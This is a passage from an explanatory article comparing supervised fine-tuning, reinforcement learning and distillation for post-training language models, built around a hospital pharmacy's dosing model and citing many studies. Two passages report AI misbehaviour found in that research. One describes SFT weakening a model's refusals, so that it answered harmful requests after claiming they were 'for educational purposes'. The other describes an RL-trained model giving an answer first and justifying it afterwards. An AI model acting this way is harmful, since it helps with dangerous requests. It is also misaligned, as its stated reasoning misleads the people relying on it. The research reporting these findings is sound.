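The quality of the demonstrations explains part of this pattern. SFT had its largest lead over RL when the demonstrations were perfect, and it fell behind when they contained only what the model could already write. Demonstration quality doesn't explain HealthBench, where SFT was furthest behind despite learning from a large teacher, and where RL had trained on similar rubrics. Demonstrations can also be correct but teach the model little. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write small programs that transform grids of numbers. The SFT data had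 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs. The model solved 18.3 percent of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts when the two-step programs in its training data needed both steps and the examples in the prompt ruled out any shorter solution that the researchers could find. It solved less than 1 percent when a one-step program could have replaced each of those two-step programs.

The pharmacy could make the same mistake. If halving the dose happens to be right in all its demonstrations, a model can learn to halve doses without learning to estimate kidney function. The pharmacy's experts should include cases where halving the dose is wrong.

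The starting success rate matters more for RL than for SFT. When Ma and Anand applied GRPO to a model that had seen only one-step programs, the model learned almost no two-step ones. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that on search-tool tasks, RL without prior SFT made correctly formatted output less common, while RL after SFT produced the main gains. Pre-training can also produce a usable success rate. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to models at various points in pre-training and found that RL worked very early and often matched SFT followed by RL. Including relevant material in the pre-training data helped more than making the model larger.

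RL can improve a model even when its starting score is low. Chen and colleagues' model started at 22.1 on HealthBench, and RL alone added 37.7 points. A rubric gives different scores to a poor answer and a slightly better one, so GRPO can make progress long before the model writes a good answer.

RL works better on random errors than on systematic ones because it needs some correct answers to reinforce. Chaudhry's untrained model got most individual attempts wrong but eventually solved nearly every problem, so almost all its errors were the kind that RL can correct. After SFT on the GPU faults, many errors seemed to be the same each time. The pharmacy can easily check which kind of error its SFT model makes by running each test question eight times. If the model gives the right dose in three of the eight answers, RL has something to reinforce, but if it gives the same wrong dose every time,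 another demonstration will probably help more.

The benefit of RL can also depend on how much room for improvement SFT leaves. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT left the HealthBench score at 36.8, and RL added 27.7 points. In Ma and Anand's experiment, GRPO's benefit shrank steadily across four starting models as the SFT improved, and disappeared for the best one. Similarly, in *PriFT* (2026), a variant of SFT produced a better starting model for reasoning tasks but left less for RL to gain, probably because the variant had concentrated the model's probability on a narrower set of solutions. But RL can still help after strong SFT, as it did for DNA and protein models in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), where most of the improvement came within the first few passes.

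A more general explanation for RL's successes is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) finds the most support for this idea among several that might explain why RL beats direct training on preference data. If a simple rule separates good answers from bad ones, a reward model can learn it from fairly little data. RL then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, instead of all possible policies. Dose calculations fit this description well, but legal translation fits it less well because the simple rule An and colleagues used had almost nothing to do with what their expert valued.

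### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, argues that it can't, because RL only amplifies good behaviour that already appears in the model's own answers. Chaudhry's result with 64 attempts supports this view, as do the experiments by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, in which RL made more problems unsolvable for the model than it made solvable.

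Ma and Anand ran one of the stricter tests. Their base model couldn't write the programs at all before fine-tuning, so any ability had to come from SFT or RL. After SFT with 100 two-step examples, GRPO raised the share of two-step tasks that the model solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 points. With 512 attempts, the SFT model caught up. GRPO didn't detectably improve results on three-step or four-step tasks. Adding partial credit to the reward didn't help, but increasing the number of two-step examples from 100 to 250 almost doubled the share that SFT alone could solve.

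By contrast, Ma and Anand cite experiments by Yuan and colleagues and others in which RL taught models to combine skills in new ways if they had already learned the individual skills. Similarly, the medical model in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* learned single facts through SFT and chains of facts through RL. Ma and Anand's model had also learned individual steps, but GRPO did not teach it to combine them. One difference is that their main experiments trained the model to write programs without reasoning first, although a version with written reasoning gave the same result. They also found that GRPO raised the probability of wrong programs faster than that of correct ones, so the idea that RL concentrates probability on correct answers doesn't fully explain what happened.

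Zhang and colleagues suggest that both sides can be right. In their account, RL adds an ability when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but still within the model's reach. If the problems are too easy, RL can only make the model more reliable, and if they are too hard, it has no successes to reinforce. This fits most of the evidence, though it is difficult to predict which problems will be within reach.

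Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Solving a problem once in 64 attempts is a generous standard, especially when the answer is a small integer that the model might guess. RL can also make a very unlikely long solution common by making each step more reliable, and researchers can disagree about whether that is a new ability or greater reliability.

SFT on a stronger model's answers doesn't have the same limit, because those answers can contain methods that the model being trained would never have tried. In the physics experiment, SFT raised the chance of solving a synthetic problem at least once in five attempts by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for RL. A pharmacy that needs a method its model has never used should therefore look for a person or another model that can demonstrate it.

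For most of the pharmacy's questions, a gain in reliability would be valuable enough. A pharmacist asks once and has no easy way to pick the right dose out of 64 different answers. A rise from 42 to 75 percent on a single attempt would matter a great deal to her, even if the original model could have found every dose given enough attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests needs this gain less, because he can let the original model try many times and keep the program that passes.

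## What happens to answers outside the training data?

A test set from the same source as the training data doesn't measure how the pharmacy's model will handle anything else. The hospital may start to measure kidney function differently, and the model will then get dosing questions unlike any it has trained on. The model may also have other work, such as drafting letters to patients, which it did well before its training on doses. The pharmacy needs to know whether the new skill carries over to unfamiliar dosing questions, and whether the model has lost older abilities. People often call both "generalisation", but a training method can do well on one and badly on the other.

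### Does the new skill carry over?

The best-known evidence in favour of RL comes from a card game and a navigation task. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave a model four cards and asked it to combine their values to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use "left" and "right" instead. SFT and RL both started from the same SFT-trained version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used equal computation.

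| Test with unfamiliar rules | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 percent probably means the model kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for something else. That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't mean the model couldn't navigate.

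The card game is a better test of the skill itself, and RL gained only three or four points on it. The gain also depended on letting the model try each problem several times, with feedback from a verifier after each try. A pharmacist would normally want the right dose on the first try, but with one try RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points with ten tries.

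Chu and colleagues also found that without any SFT, the model gave rambling answers that received no usable reward. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rules. If the pharmacy plans to use RL, it should keep the SFT stage short.

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The reward was 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. RL and SFT did about equally well on new questions from the same exams. On 818 health questions from a different test, RL scored about 8 points higher than SFT.

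That gap is probably too large to be chance, but it may not be due to the difference between RL and SFT. The RL model reasoned before it answered, while the SFT model answered immediately because its training data contained only questions and answer letters. A fairer comparison would have included reasoning in the SFT data. The RL model's reasoning also wasn't always genuine, because during training it learned to give an answer first and justify it afterwards.

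### When SFT generalises too

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran SFT on worked solutions that included the reasoning. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with correct answers. They then trained smaller models on these solutions and tested them on subjects other than mathematics.

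The results depended heavily on when the model was tested. Before SFT on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 27.3 percent after one pass through the training data and 48.5 percent after eight. A team that stopped after one pass would have concluded that this training damages scientific reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote very long, aimless answers, but they later became shorter and more accurate.

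Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, using the same questions, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates.

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 51.2% |
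| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

SFT did better on all five tests, including the three outside mathematics. SFT scored 68.9 percent on following instructions, and two versions of GRPO scored 65.9 and 69.7 percent.

Ren and colleagues warn against treating this as a general ranking, because they did not give both methods the same total computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward. SFT also trained on a larger model's full reasoning, while GRPO had only the questions and their answers. Still, the result shows that SFT can generalise, and GRPO also improved on every test.

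The results depended heavily on the quality of the solutions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 percent. Long solutions to a simple number game raised the same model's science score from 44.1 to 53.0 percent, although the game contains no science. The model had apparently learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning a failed approach. A model with 1.7 billion parameters mostly copied the length of the solutions and gained little or nothing.

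The demonstrations also have to suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after SFT on solutions written by a Qwen model, a smaller Qwen model beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, while a Gemma model got worse on a much wider range of tests. The paper's explanation is that RL reinforces every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. In vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that filtering the SFT data narrows the gap with RL.

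Terse answers from busy pharmacists are therefore a risky training set for the pharmacy. Demonstrations should show the calculation and cover several ways of measuring kidney function, so that the model is more likely to check which one the question uses. The pharmacy should also reserve one kind of case, such as all questions about one class of antibiotics, for testing only.

### Why RL tends to forget less

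Training on a new task can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They measured forgetting in the language model with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

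A method can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tests hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. They averaged it over the original model's answers, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the new model's:

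KL = sum over answers of [ original probability × log( original probability / new probability ) ]

Two models can be equally good at a task and still differ in this distance. Suppose the correct dose is two grams, and the pharmacy's verifier accepts either "2 g" or "2000 mg".

| Answer | Original model | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 g" | 40% | 72% | 10% |
| "2000 mg" | 10% | 18% | 80% |
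| Wrong dose | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.51 | 1.15 |

Both policies give the right dose 90 percent of the time, but one is more than twice as far from the original model as the other. RL tends to reach the closer policy because it reinforces whichever correct wording the model already uses. SFT on demonstrations from a pharmacist who always writes doses in milligrams leads to the more distant one. If the pharmacist usually wrote "2 g", SFT could also end up close to the original model.

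To test this idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones in handwritten images. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

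SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused no more forgetting than RL itself. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from the answers a model trains on rather than from the RL algorithm.

Training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the starting model, but the answers have to come from a recent version of the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT using only the starting model's answers caused severe forgetting, while sampling new answers at the start of each pass could be enough to reduce it. This gives a pharmacy that uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning another reason to sample new answers between passes.

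### How well the explanation holds up

Some later work supports the link between distance and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT on a small mathematics model produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the original. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL-trained model that kept more of its old ability than an SFT-trained one despite a larger KL divergence. A large distance is a useful warning sign during training, but the pharmacy should still test the abilities it cares about. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a shift on one task damages others.

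A model trained with RL can also forget little while failing to learn the new task. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe chest X-rays. GRPO kept its score on a general image test at about 2,350 points, but the overlap between its descriptions and the doctors' reports stayed at 0.12. This was the cold-start problem again, because the model almost never wrote an acceptable description by itself. SFT raised the overlap to 0.34, but the general score fell from 2,333 to 1,623. When they added the doctor's report to a group of the model's attempts only if all of those attempts had failed, the overlap reached 0.34 and the general score stayed at 2,345.

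Average scores can also miss the loss that matters most. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, SFT on long mathematics solutions improved the 14-billion-parameter model on most tests but weakened its refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, measured on a fixed set, rose from 20 to 54 percent. The model's output often began with a warning, followed by reasoning that the request was for educational purposes, and then the requested help. SFT on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised the share only to 23 percent. A hospital would care about weaker refusals in its dosing model, even if it might not care about worse programming.

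### Training on a company's documents

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows how large the trade-off can be when a model learns private facts. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and could still follow instructions. It started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model already extensively post-trained, and measured both abilities.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
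|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's recall but nearly halved its ability to follow instructions. RL would not have been a practical alternative for facts the model had never seen.

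Mixing in general chat data prevented most of the damage but reduced recall somewhat. The chat data consisted of ordinary requests with answers from the original Qwen3-8B. These answers worked better than ones from the larger Qwen3-32B, as you'd expect if staying close to the original model reduces forgetting. But no proportion of chat data fully preserved the original score. Even SFT on only a model's own answers made it worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggest that each small batch differs slightly by chance from the model's usual answers, and that these differences build up over many updates.

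The last stage was on-policy distillation, in which the original Qwen3-8B scored every token of the new model's answers to prompts unrelated to the documents. This brought instruction following back to within two points of the original model's score. Recall also rose from 36 to 41 percent, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions in general.

### What the remedies cost

People often try LoRA first to reduce forgetting, since it changes so few weights. In the company-document experiment, the model trained with LoRA learned fewer facts and still forgot things it had learned before. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting also occurs with very small datasets. They used LoRA to train models on 1,000 examples of simple writing tasks, such as composing headlines.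 A 14-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests fell from 68.3 to about 47, slightly below the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning.

The researchers tried adding a KL penalty to SFT and mixing ordinary web text in with the examples. The table gives averages over four model sizes, in points out of 100.

| Training with LoRA | Loss on general tests | Gain on the new task |
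|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With one web text per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a KL penalty of 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With web text and a KL penalty of 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With web text and a KL penalty of 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The stronger penalty almost eliminated forgetting but also limited the gain in the new skill. The weaker one, combined with web text, removed about four-fifths of the forgetting without reducing that gain. Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with X-rays, where a KL penalty during SFT prevented about two-thirds of the loss in general score but lowered the overlap with doctors' reports from 0.34 to 0.27.

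A theoretical argument also supports mixing in general data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. Ideal SFT on new data alone reduces the old behaviour's share to zero, while a mixture with 30 percent old data keeps it at exactly 30 percent. The company's assistant kept far more than 30 percent of its ability, probably because a real model can partly infer from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate.

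These remedies add little to the computing bill. Adding one general example per demonstration doubles the training computation, and a KL penalty adds at most 50%. For the pharmacy's 1,000 demonstrations, either costs a dollar or two. Distillation costs more. With Thinking Machines' usual batch of 64 prompts and four answers per prompt, a hundred steps would produce 25,600 answers. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, and sampling, scoring and training each cost $0.44 per million tokens, the total is about $34.

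The engineer's time costs much more than that. If choosing the mixture, setting up distillation and running general tests takes 15 hours at $100 an hour, and the pharmacy runs the distillation five times, SFT costs about $1,670 more than in the earlier estimate. If RL needs none of this work, the two methods cost the same when the pharmacist's time costs about $51 an hour, down from $67. RL may need some of it, though, because the RL project also starts with SFT on 100 demonstrations, and the pharmacy should run the same general tests with either method.

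## Can distillation deliver the gains of reinforcement learning for less?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to answer like another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on them with SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. If a suitable teacher already exists, on-policy distillation can beat RL with about a tenth of the GPU time, at least in mathematics. Having to train the teacher first removes most of that saving.

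### How on-policy distillation works

The student first answers a question, as it would in RL. The teacher then processes that answer in a single forward pass, without writing anything, and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. Each token's advantage is the difference between the two models' log probabilities:

advantage of token yₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

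Here π is the student. The training program then runs an ordinary policy-gradient update, using these advantages instead of the ones GRPO would calculate from rewards.

Suppose the correct dose is 2 g once daily, and the student's answer begins "2 g twice".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| "g" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
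| "twice" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |

Distillation makes "2" slightly more likely, does not change the probability of "g", and makes "twice" much less likely. GRPO with a verifier would penalise all three tokens equally, even though "2" and "g" were right.

If you average the advantage over every token the student might write at one position, you get minus the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = sum over tokens v of π(v) × log[ π(v) / π_teacher(v) ]

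It is "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting.

Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that started this wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it was predictable from the preceding text.

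Feedback on every token carries far more information than one reward per answer, as the section on computation explains. It also addresses the student's own mistakes, whereas SFT on the teacher's answers covers only the situations the teacher gets into. The pharmacy would need only questions for training, with no reference answers, rubric or verifier, and it might not need many questions. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on a competition test.

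The student copies the teacher's errors as readily as its good answers, so pharmacists would have to check the teacher's doses before distillation. The teacher also has to assign probabilities to text it didn't generate, which any open-weight model can do.

### What the savings figures measure

Distillation can save computation over RL only by needing fewer answers, because it doesn't reduce the computation per answer. Sampling from and updating an 8-billion-parameter student takes about 64 billion operations per token. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs another 64 billion to process each token, so each answer takes twice as much computation as in RL with a small verifier and no KL penalty.

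The best-known evidence is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with SFT on larger models' answers. They then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation, both on mathematics and programming questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
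| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

At $1.50 per GPU-hour, RL would cost about $27,000 and distillation about $2,700. These figures cover training the student but not the teachers, which were larger Qwen3 models trained in a four-stage process that included RL.

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with its own software. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, and the company compared ways to raise that score to 70 percent.

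| Training | AIME 2024 | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | about 70%, extrapolated | 15 × 10²⁰ | 34 × 10²⁰ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 0.82 × 10²⁰ | 0.84 × 10²⁰ |

Distillation took 9 times less computation than the extra SFT if the teacher's answers were already published, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to write them. Thinking Machines estimated the extra SFT by extending the trend from the first 400,000 prompts, so both ratios depend on that trend continuing. It did not run RL for this comparison either, but took the Qwen team's score and GPU-hours and estimated that RL would need about as much computation as the extra SFT. It also counted the teacher's computation for a 32-billion-parameter model, although the run used an 8-billion-parameter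 teacher that worked slightly better.

The ratios leave out the first round of SFT, which both routes need. With that round included, distillation saves a factor of about 3.4 if the answers already exist, or 4.4 if they don't. A pharmacy that starts from a model with plenty of post-training could skip most of the first round, which might bring its savings closer to the original ratios.

Thinking Machines also reports a 50- to 100-fold saving from a different experiment. The company trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the RL-trained model in fewer than 10 steps, and each step used less compute because distillation worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. The saving applies only to copying a good policy that has already been found. If the RL run costs $1,000, the copy costs another $10 to $20, so the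 pharmacy spends $1,010 to $1,020 in total.

A smaller comparison has the same limitation. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of on-policy distillation on a 1.7-billion-parameter student that initially scored 10 percent on AIME 2024. The variant raised the score above 41 percent in 150 updates, while GRPO raised it to about 25 percent in the same number of updates and 35 percent after 240. The teacher was a larger model that had already been trained with GRPO for 105 steps. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training, and the student never matched its teacher's performance.

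Nearly all of these savings are in mathematics, where strong teacher models are easy to find. None of the comparisons involves a specialised subject that general models know poorly.

### Does the student learn anything new?

The Qwen team also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL did not. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled model solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024, up from 90.0. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gain was one problem, the same as on AIME 2025.

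*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distilled a GRPO-trained model into a smaller one that had had no post-training. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 4.2 to 12.0 percent with a single attempt, but fell from 70.0 to 53.3 percent with 1,024 attempts.

The same trade-off often occurs with RL. Judging from the formula, it probably occurs here because the student's own probabilities weight the reverse KL, so the method mostly adjusts the probabilities of tokens the student already uses. If the student needs a drug code that it never writes, SFT has to come first, as it does with RL.

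### When a stronger teacher fails

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a teacher with higher scores often doesn't produce a better student. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics with two different teachers. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on the same kind of data. The other was a copy of the student that had been through RL, and it scored slightly lower than the larger model. Distilling from the RL-trained copy closed more than 80 percent of the gap between student and teacher, while distilling from the larger model produced no improvement.

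The RL-trained copy then became the student. Distilling from the larger model erased everything it had gained from RL, even though the larger model had the higher score. Distilling from its own earlier version, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect. On-policy distillation seems to copy a teacher's reasoning patterns, whether or not they account for its score. The two teachers had learned the same patterns from the same data, so the student could learn nothing new from either.

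The teacher's feedback is also useful only if its reasoning is close enough to the student's. Li and colleagues compared two teachers of similar ability and got better results from the one whose most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's. SFT on 200,000 of the other teacher's answers brought the student closer to that teacher, and distillation from it then worked much better. For a small pharmacy project, an SFT stage of that size could use up much of the saving.

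The teacher's probabilities also become a worse guide as a student's answer gets longer, because the answer moves further from anything the teacher would have written. When Li and colleagues had a teacher take over unfinished answers, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points if it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were capped at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at 10,000 and above.

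Before training anything, the pharmacy could run the same test by stopping its student model partway through a hundred dosing answers and letting the proposed teacher finish them. If the teacher gets no more doses right than the student does, it is probably the wrong teacher.

### Using the model as its own teacher

A pharmacy with no better model to use as a teacher might be able to make one by giving its own model extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used one model as both student and teacher, a method called self-distillation. The student's prompt contained only a mathematics problem, while the teacher's also included a worked solution. Each problem needed one answer of up to 1,024 tokens, compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO.

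Self-distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average over three competition tests from 37.1 to 42.5 percent after 100 steps, while GRPO reached 37.7 at its best. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 61.8 percent and reached 63.4 with self-distillation and 64.0 with GRPO. Self-distillation was much cheaper, but clearly more accurate only for the smallest model.

Self-distillation can also harm performance. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tried it on five models that reason at length before answering, and all five got worse. They also tried a larger teacher for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without the solutions.

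| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average on three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, given the problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, given the solution as well | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, given the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped, but not when its prompt contained the solution. A model that can see the solution rarely needs to write "wait" or try another approach, so it gives those tokens a low probability. The student then learns to stop checking its work, even though it won't have the solution when a pharmacist asks it a question. The damage appeared mainly when the models could write very long answers. Switching off long reasoning during training prevented the damage in the only model tested that way, but that model didn't improve either.

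In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (November 2026) questioned whether students learn from the solutions at all. Zhao and colleagues had capped the largest differences between student and teacher to keep training stable. He, Li and colleagues found that with this cap, the student moved away from the teacher during training and wrote longer answers. When they deliberately pushed the student away from the teacher, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.5 to 73.8 percent. It still reached 71.5 percent when the teacher's solutions belonged to unrelated problems.

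A simpler explanation for that rise is that the model started reasoning at length again. He and colleagues switched off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode for every run. Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8 percent for the same model with the mode on, before any extra training. Zhao and colleagues' gains came on top of that mode, so the result from He and colleagues may not explain them. If the pharmacy tries self-distillation, it should repeat the run with the reference answers shuffled between questions. If the shuffled run does just as well, the model isn't learning about doses.

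The extra information can also be an instruction. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the software company Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour in the teacher's prompt, and its coding model learns to behave that way without the hint. A pharmacy could try putting a page of its handbook in the teacher's prompt, but the student would first need some chance of writing the local dose.

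### Training specialists and merging them

For many narrow subjects, no better teacher exists. The pharmacy would have to train one, which would take the same experts, rewards and failed runs as before, and it could then use that model directly. Distillation is still useful if the hospital wants a smaller copy or needs to restore general skills, as in the company-document experiment. It can also combine several specialists in one model.

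Large developers now use distillation mainly to merge specialist models. Skills learned in one stage of RL tend to fade during the next, so a developer trains a separate specialist for each domain, then uses the specialists as teachers for a single student. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models built this way. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, and are better only because each has had extra training in one domain.

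*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a small model that runs on robots. The model first went through general SFT. Copies of it then became specialists in mathematics, programming, following instructions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions, through SFT, RL or both. Finally, the general model answered prompts from every domain, and the specialist in each prompt's domain scored the answer's tokens. The general model was trained on both these scores and a verifier's reward for the finished answer, so it wasn't only imitating the specialists.

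The closest case to the pharmacy's is a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, described in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). NAVER trained four specialist models. Three were trained on questions with known answers. The fourth was trained to advise patients and clinicians, using SFT and then RL with rubrics. NAVER then merged the four into one model and compared it with a single model trained by RL on all four kinds of task.

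| Model, without long reasoning | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.0 | 37.9 | 53.9 |
| Best specialist on each test | 46.0 | 59.6 | 56.6 |
| RL on all tasks together | 43.6 | 58.3 | 50.6 |
| Specialists merged by distillation | 41.9 | 50.2 | 56.3 |

The merged model improved on all three tests but kept only 57 percent of the best specialist's gain on HealthBench Professional. Joint RL did better than the merged model on both conversation tests and worse on the exam. Over six medical tests, the merged model averaged 66.1 and joint RL averaged 65.9.

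The exam result is also weaker evidence against joint RL than it looks. The joint RL run started from a model that had already lost 5.6 points on the exam during SFT, and RL recovered 2.3 of them, whereas the merged model started from the original model. NAVER ran most versions only once, and its HealthBench scores don't correct for the advantage of longer answers.

Other teams disagree about how much of the specialists' skill a merged model keeps. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says its merged model matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The student picked up little of the mathematics specialist's advantage, mainly because feedback on following instructions was too strong. Weakening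 that feedback recovered most of the loss. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces similar imbalances partly to answer length, since a domain with longer answers supplies more tokens to learn from.

Merging also makes the engineering harder. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, which could not all fit on the GPUs together, so the software had to swap them in one at a time. A pharmacy that needs only dosing answers doesn't need to merge models. If the hospital also wants letters to patients, which need a different reward, it could train two small specialists, merge them, and compare the result with a single model trained on both tasks.

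## When is supervised fine-tuning, or no training at all, enough?

Before the pharmacy pays for RL, it should find out how far its model is from being good enough, and why. It can learn most of this from six tests, which take about $5,500 of pharmacists' time. That time goes into questions, demonstrations and reward checks that an RL project would need anyway.

| Test | What to look for | Decision |
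|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, with retrieval | The model is accurate enough | Don't train |
| SFT on 100 demonstrations | Accuracy still rises as demonstrations are added | Write more demonstrations |
| Eight answers to each question | The right answer appears sometimes | RL may be able to make it more common |
| Comparison of the wrong answers | The model makes the same mistake every time | Add demonstrations or correct the prompt |
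| Spread of scores within each group | Most groups have identical scores | Find harder questions or a finer reward before RL |
| Two experts and the reward mark the same answers | They disagree | Settle the marking standard before training |

### The tests in the pharmacy

The results in this example are invented. The pharmacy wants the model to give the right dose on 95 percent of questions, with a pharmacist checking every answer. It tests the model on 200 questions with known doses.

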